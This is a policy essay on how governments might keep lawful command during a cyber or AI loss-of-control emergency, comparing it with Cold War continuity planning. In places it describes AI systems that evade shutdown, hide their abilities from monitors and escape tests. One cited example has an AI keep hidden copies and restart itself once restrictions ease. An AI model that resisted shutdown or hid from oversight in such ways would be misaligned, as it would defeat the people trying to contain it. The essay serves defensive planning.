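The method also takes little work. Mengesha and colleagues advise governments to name a lead institution for each type of crisis and to check their existing contacts with AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators. On September 11 the FAA and the Pentagon lacked this kind of arrangement, which a day's work beforehand might have provided. But the method does not specify when a government should act, so the thresholds for action are still missing.

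### What governments have in late 2026

By December 2026 governments had better arrangements for hearing about an AI emergency than for acting on one. In California, for example, large AI developers regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally. These summaries are due every three months unless a developer sets another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Besides the 24-hour reports on life-threatening incidents, developers must report other critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to the statute reproduced by Counsel Stack. The office must restrict reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know, which protects sensitive information, but whoever would run the state's response should be among those with access.

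Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations on November 18 that would let California order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require companies to develop verified protocols for containing their models. These are only recommendations, and a trade blog, Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, objects that the published summary does not specify what evidence would amount to an emergency. It raises the same objection to the SAFE AI Act, a proposal three members of the U.S. House outlined a day later that would let the federal government stop models that posed a "serious and immediate danger."

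An earlier federal bill is much more specific. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in July, and Congress has not passed it. The secretary of homeland security could order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after determining that one of these had happened:

- The system interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It unintentionally killed at least ten people or did at least $100 million in economic damage.
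- It concealed its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended.

The company would have to save the model and its activity records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. It could appeal, but the order would stay in force during the appeal, and disobeying it could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

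Three of the four thresholds can be met without anyone being hurt. Taken literally, the fourth covers a great many minor misbehaviors, so the secretary would have to decide which ones to take seriously. The bill requires only that the action be proportionate.

In other respects the bill is too narrow. It exempts incidents during structured testing. The OpenAI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 were in training and tests, and lawyers could argue over whether the exemption still applies once an agent has escaped from a test. The bill also covers only systems that a company makes available to others and that bring in at least $500 million a year, which would probably leave out a dangerous model that its developer had not yet released. Rep. Lieu's office has acknowledged that the bill would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and no company could switch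 off.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill touches on continuity. When writing the rules, the secretary would have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether to require companies to move dependent services to a backup or an older version of the model. But the secretary would not have to impose that requirement. A benefits office that relied on the model might get its warning just as the service stopped. Companies would also need a way to check that an order was genuine, because a forged order would itself be an effective attack.

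The federal government's existing measures were more modest. An executive order of June 2 asked AI companies to let the government examine their models' hacking abilities up to 30 days before wider release, but participation is voluntary. The government also has a National Cyber Incident Response Plan, first published in 2016. Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, describes a draft update from December 2024 that grades incidents from zero to five. Level five, "black," is an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives. An AI incident that spread through computer networks could fit that scale, but the scale measures consequences, and an AI system that was quietly escaping its overseers might not have caused any yet.

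Britain has begun planning specifically for AI incidents. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), officials are working with the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. They expect a major incident could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are used to. Ministers are also considering whether to strengthen a cybersecurity bill to protect hospitals and utilities against a loss of control, and how to collect reports of near misses. Separately, the UK Government (2026) has asked for views ahead of a review of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the national framework for responding to crises.

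In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham calls on countries to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. This principle does not specify what officials should do if humans lose control. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, seems aware of the difference between stating a principle and putting it into practice. In his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he recalled that Britain's early laws against child labor achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

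Britain could do the detailed work through its National Capabilities Assessment, which in 2026 tested all 23 of the country's emergency response capabilities and, for the first time, had a separate team look for flaws in the results. But Mengesha and colleagues found that the national risk register treated AI as a long-term pressure rather than a possible sudden emergency, and that no public body was responsible for working out what government departments would need in an AI emergency.

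## Which Cold War assumptions hold in a cyber or AI breakdown

Cold War planners preparing for nuclear war expected some warning, a danger with a location, and an enemy they could name. They also assumed that people could trust messages from their leaders, that successors would have a working state to command, and that the attack would end. Some of these assumptions were doubtful even for nuclear war.

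Planners still tend to prepare for the disaster they have in mind. Mengesha and colleagues point out that in the 2000s the American government used 15 national planning scenarios to work out which emergency capabilities it needed, and that 12 of the scenarios involved terrorism.

| Assumption | Nuclear attack | Cyberattack | Accidental loss of control | Adversarial loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
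| There is some warning | Hours, later minutes | Rarely | Minutes at most in a cascade | Perhaps months of ambiguous signs |
| The danger has a location | Yes | Shared networks matter more than distance | Same | Only until the system spreads |
| The enemy is known | Yes | Often not for months | There is no enemy | Perhaps not |
| Messages from leaders can be trusted | Yes for launch orders, less so for others | Not if intruders use staff accounts | Yes, but the data behind them may be wrong | No |
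| Successors can command a working state | Doubtful | Yes, slowly and by hand | Yes, until services fail | Depends on what officials shut down |
| The attack ends | Yes, if someone can negotiate | Usually, after a long cleanup | Probably, once systems are disconnected | Perhaps never provably |

### Warning and location

President Reagan's first full briefing on nuclear war, in February 1982, allowed for at most about 25 minutes' warning, according to the outline published in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*. The alarm could be false, as it was in 1979 and again in 1980, but everyone knew it meant a nuclear attack. The first signs of a cyber or AI breakdown could be mistaken for a routine technical fault, such as a server that needs restarting.

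Cyberattacks often allow more time than a nuclear strike but give less warning. Criminals entered Costa Rica's finance ministry at least five days before its systems failed, and the Australian prime minister's office learned of the Medicare breach after 92 days. An accidental cascade of failures might be over in minutes. An AI system working against its overseers might give the longest warning, through small deceptions over many months, each with an innocent explanation.

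If nobody can tell when to board it, a waiting helicopter is much less useful than officials who are already outside Washington.

Distance protected people from bombs, but in a network failure a site's distance from headquarters matters less than which systems the two share. A bunker in Virginia that gets its email, login checks and electricity from the same suppliers as the Treasury could fail at the same moment. An ordinary school with a generator, a well and paper files might be a better backup site.

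If a dangerous AI system spread from one data center to thousands of household devices, officials could not identify a safe area and move the government there.

Dispersing leaders is still worthwhile, because a cyberattack can accompany a physical one and because leaders keep gathering in one place. Ornstein and Marshall's *Our Perilous Succession Process* describes the 2026 White House Correspondents' Dinner, for which there was no designated survivor. Everyone in the line of succession was in the same hotel ballroom except Chuck Grassley, the 92-year-old president pro tempore of the Senate.

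### Enemies and messages

Nuclear planners knew who the enemy was but were less good at judging its intentions. Reagan's advisers were slow to see that Soviet leaders feared an American first strike and had told their spies to look for signs of one.

After a cyberattack, officials may not be able to identify the attacker for months. In an AI incident, they may not even know whether there is an attacker. Gruetzemacher describes "emergent autonomous dynamics," in which AI systems embedded in several kinds of infrastructure begin to reinforce one another's behavior. The result resembles a coordinated attack, even though none of the systems has a harmful goal. Officials who mistook such an accident for an attack might cut off a region's power unnecessarily. If they mistook an attack for an accident, they might reconnect the system that was attacking them.

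Communications often failed in Cold War planning. The hotline to Moscow went down during the March 1982 exercises, for example. To allow for lost contact, presidents from Eisenhower onward had secretly authorized some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons.

Forgery was less of a worry, at least for launch orders, because the president carried a card of codes that proved his identity. On his last day in office, Reagan wanted to give the card back, but his national security adviser, Colin Powell, told him to wait, and he kept it until George H. W. Bush had taken the oath. The proof of authority therefore belonged to the office and passed to the next president at a fixed moment.

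Governors, power companies and most civilian departments had nothing like this card. That mattered less when forging an order took a gifted mimic and access to the right telephone line. Software can now imitate a voice convincingly, and an intruder with stolen passwords can send orders from a real official's account. After an accident, a message would probably be genuine, but the official who sent it might be relying on false readings. An adversarial AI system might also control the tools that staff used to check messages.

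### Command and an ending

The weakest assumption in nuclear planning was that successors would have a working state to govern. One federal plan from the 1950s assumed that an attack would kill 48 million people at once and leave the relocation sites barely able to operate. A CIA official who reviewed the 1982 exercises was skeptical of "some 30 people somehow managing" a world war, foreign relations and a country of 250 million.

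Cyber and AI breakdowns threaten staff less than nuclear war does. Ransomware leaves clerks, nurses and soldiers alive, and Costa Rica's treasury kept working by hand after an attack. But surviving staff can do less if they have forgotten how to work without AI, or if officials have to switch off networks or electricity to contain an AI system.

A nuclear war would eventually end because arsenals are finite. But planners also wanted to be able to stop one early, which required surviving enemy leaders to negotiate with. A directive from President Carter allowed for leaving Soviet leaders off the target list. A former Pentagon official quoted by the National Security Archive said that, in practice, military planners defined "city" in such a way that cities would have been destroyed even under an order to spare them. After the 1982 exercises, a senior Pentagon official concluded that the government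 needed to prepare better for using the hotline.

A cyberattack is effectively over when staff trust their machines again, while an accident probably ends once operators have disconnected the systems and fixed the fault.

It could be impossible to show that an adversarial incident was over, so an emergency law written to last until the danger had passed might never expire. In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, an AI system leaves behind a small hidden program that follows the news. When reports suggest that officials are relaxing the restrictions, the program restarts the system from its scattered copies. He expects the restarted system to run slowly but to have learned from its first failure.

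### Two acting presidents

The Continuity of Government Commission's *The Continuity of the Presidency* (2009) begins with a fictional scenario in which an airliner hits the Capitol during the State of the Union address. For more than an hour the secretary of agriculture, the designated survivor, hesitates to take the oath because someone higher in the line of succession may be alive. Rescuers then find the speaker of the House, who takes over the presidency the next day.

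The Commission also raises a harder case, in which the secretary of state, who ranks above the secretary of agriculture, was alive all along but out of contact. The 1947 act suggests that a cabinet member acting as president stays on if a higher-ranking colleague recovers from an incapacity, but it does not settle what happens if the colleague was never incapacitated.

Forged orders and failing networks could produce this dispute even with the Capitol still standing. In one scenario, telephone networks and parts of the eastern power grid begin to fail one January afternoon. Two hours later, a gas explosion at a ceremony kills the president and vice president. The House has no speaker, as in October 2023, and the president pro tempore is in the hospital and cannot serve. The secretary of state is next in line, followed by the secretary of the treasury.

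At six o'clock the treasury secretary, at a relocation site in Virginia, receives a message that the secretary of state's plane has crashed. The message is forged, but it comes through the official system, so the treasury secretary takes the oath. The plane has actually landed safely in Alaska, where the secretary of state reads a false report that the treasury secretary died in the explosion, and takes the oath at nine. By midnight one acting president has ordered power companies to shut down the eastern grid to stop whatever is spreading through it, while the other has ordered them to keep it running for the hospitals.

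The outages gave two hours' warning, but they looked like those caused by the run of bad software updates in November 2026, so nobody checked where the successors were. Being away from Washington kept both officials safe from the explosion, but it also put them more than 5,000 kilometers apart and left each dependent on the network that carried the forgeries.

Neither of them knows who the enemy is. Each may suspect that the other is an impostor or an imitated voice. Both could also be misled by an honest mistake, like the report on September 11, half an hour after a plane had crashed, that it was still flying.

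A dispute over who is president is more dangerous when the state still largely works. After a nuclear war, two rival presidents might have had little left to command. After a cyber or AI breakdown, governors, some two million federal employees and an army would still be waiting for instructions, and some might obey one claimant while the rest obeyed the other. The armed forces could settle the dispute by obeying whoever reached the Pentagon first. According to Mann, control of the military is one of the tests the American government uses to decide whether to deal with a foreign leader after a coup. But the person who controls the military may not be the one with the legal right to govern.

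Restoring the networks would not necessarily end the dispute. Both officials gave up their cabinet posts to take the oath, so whoever steps aside will have no office. In the Continuity of Government Commission's story, this happens to the secretary of agriculture after thirteen hours as president. A claimant with honest doubts about the law would also have a strong personal reason not to step aside.

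*The 1947 Act and the Judiciary* (2022), remarks from Fordham's 2022 program on presidential succession, discusses whether courts would decide a disputed succession. Even if they would, the Supreme Court needs six justices to issue a decision, and with the networks down, gathering six might take days.

### What codes, paper and radio would change

Suppose that everyone in the line of succession carried a printed card of one-time codes, and that the Pentagon, the state capitals and the control rooms of large power companies kept matching copies in their safes. A caller would read out the next code on the card. If each code were two words drawn at random from a list of 2,000, each guess by an impostor would have a one in four million chance of being right.

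The secretary of state's bodyguards would also need a card, so that they could confirm the secretary's death. The treasury secretary would then have seen that the report of the crash had no valid code, and would have kept looking.

An attacker who controlled the line could let the real code through and change the order that followed, so the recipient would have to call back by another route and hear the order again. Staff would have to print the code cards on a machine that had never been connected to a network. Even then, a code would prove only who is speaking, not whether that person is entitled to be president.

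Paper records would help here. A printed line of succession with names, photographs and signatures would let the night manager of a power company see that the secretary of state comes before the secretary of the treasury. If each claimant also kept a signed log of when they took the oath and gave each order, a court could later work out which orders were valid.

Shortwave radio signals bounce off the upper atmosphere, so Virginia could have talked to Alaska without telephone lines or satellites. A five-minute conversation at six o'clock would have shown that the secretary of state was alive, and the treasury secretary would have had no reason to take the oath. Radio is slow and often noisy. Anyone can also listen in or impersonate someone, so it would be safe only in combination with the cards.

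These measures would probably have prevented this dispute, but not every version of it. If the secretary of state had really been out of reach for a day, the treasury secretary would have taken the oath in good faith. The next morning everyone would know who both people were and when each had sworn, but the law would still not specify which of them was president. To prevent that, Congress would have had to decide beforehand how long to search for a missing successor and whether one who is found late takes over.

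### The sceptical case

Journalist Garrett Graff spent three years researching a history of the government's doomsday plans. In a passage that appears in NextDraft's *What's On Second?*, he writes that one stark finding was "just how uncertain the whole process is."

Gruetzemacher doubts that governments have good plans for feeding people through a national shutdown. He cites Graff's history to argue that continuity planners also struggled to prepare for civilization-scale disruption under political constraints. He gives no examples, but the audits of the 1970s contain many.

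Political constraints could be at least as strong for AI. Britain's national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and anything with less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year, according to Mengesha and colleagues. An official who wanted to plan for a loss of control over AI might struggle to get that risk included.

Even with a perfect plan, a surviving cabinet can do little if most of the population is dead or nobody can dislodge the AI system. The plan could even make things worse, because an AI system that could forge a succession would gain a working chain of command.

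Researchers have asked a similar question about refuges, shelters stocked and staffed so that a few people could survive a global catastrophe and help rebuild. Beckstead (2015) argues in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* that a refuge is worth building only if a catastrophe occurs, the people inside survive it, and they can help civilization recover in a way that people outside could not.

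Beckstead counts continuity-of-government bunkers, which exist in at least nine countries, as unintended refuges. He doubts that officials would reach them in time after a missile warning. He also notes that Mount Weather was at first all-male, which would have made it poorly suited to repopulating the country.

He groups runaway AI with alien invasion as "overkill" scenarios, in which a powerful hostile force would have little trouble destroying any survivors. Even advocates of refuges make only limited claims for them. Linch, in *Help us make civilizational refuges happen*, recommends them against "non-agentic" dangers, meaning those that are not trying to kill anyone. That would include an escaped engineered virus, but not a hostile AI system.

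Some writers are more hopeful about survival. *How to survive in an AGI cataclysm*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends some preparation because the chances of survival "are never zero." A reader objected that people would need to be valuable to the AI system or take many resources to kill, not just be harmless. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant in a forecasting tournament who thought the most common argument there against extinction by AI was how hard it would be to kill nearly everyone. That may be right, but scattered people hiding from an AI system would not be a government.

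The best reply to the sceptics is that many severe disasters would still leave people to govern. Mengesha and colleagues classified only 7 of their roughly 28 AI crisis scenarios as existential. The rest were national or global disasters, even though the team had chosen the more severe scenario whenever several fitted. The counts don't measure how likely each kind of disaster is, but they show that it is easy to imagine terrible AI incidents in which a government would still matter.

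A government has more to do when more people survive a disaster, since they need someone to ration fuel, settle disputes and keep hospitals supplied. Beckstead considers refuges unnecessary in "underkill" disasters, which leave enough people, resources and coordination for recovery, but a government would still have this work to do. Among severe disasters, he sees more promise for refuges in a social collapse, where the people inside could stay organized while other survivors struggled to find one another. A working government could keep a whole country organized.

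The sceptics are right about priorities for the very worst cases. Mengesha and colleagues looked for abilities that are needed only in existential scenarios and found forms of containment, such as containing AI models or the computing power they run on. Bunkers cannot replace containment, but continuity planning could still help by making sure that someone with lawful authority is available to order it while it can still work.

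### Too much power or none

Secret emergency powers can preserve a lawful government, but they can also help whoever holds them stay in power. The Reagan teams are a worrying precedent. Mann told ABC News that no federal law had ever authorized the plan, and the planners preferred to govern without Congress, which is best placed to take those powers back.

The president's secret emergency documents raise the same concern. Miles Taylor, a former chief of staff at the Department of Homeland Security, calls them the "Doomsday Book" and warns that a president could abuse them, according to IBTimes UK's *Ex-DHS Chief Warns Donald Trump 'Doomsday Book' Allows Censorship and Martial Law*. Taylor served under President Trump and later publicly criticized him. Outsiders can't judge how serious the danger is because they can't read the documents.

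An acting president could do great harm even after a lawful succession. In the Continuity of Government Commission's story, the former speaker orders covert attacks abroad, starts planning two invasions and declares martial law within a day or so of taking over. Neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has enough members left to object.

The danger would remain even if a plan left out emergency powers. If nobody had lawful authority, people would probably obey whoever could enforce an order or control a vital service, such as a general, a governor with loyal troops, or the company that ran the networks. Whoever took charge this way would have no fixed term and no legal duty to hand power back. In an AI incident, the technicians able to shut the system down might also refuse to act without a lawful order, and the delay could make containment impossible.

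A lack of authority does most harm in the first hours and days, when someone has to decide what to shut down, while entrenched power is more of a threat after weeks or months, when officials have grown used to governing without the usual limits. This is a good reason to make emergency powers narrow, easy to start and hard to extend, with an end date that does not depend on proving the danger is over. With a fixed end date, the powers might lapse during a crisis if Congress could not meet to renew them, but the president, or whoever was lawfully acting as president, would still have the ordinary powers of the office.

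Secrecy about the emergency powers themselves is harder to defend in an AI breakdown than it was in the Cold War, because it would help a forger. A governor who has never seen a genuine emergency directive cannot tell when a forged one claims powers no president has. If the government published the texts in advance, the governor could check the directive against a printed copy.
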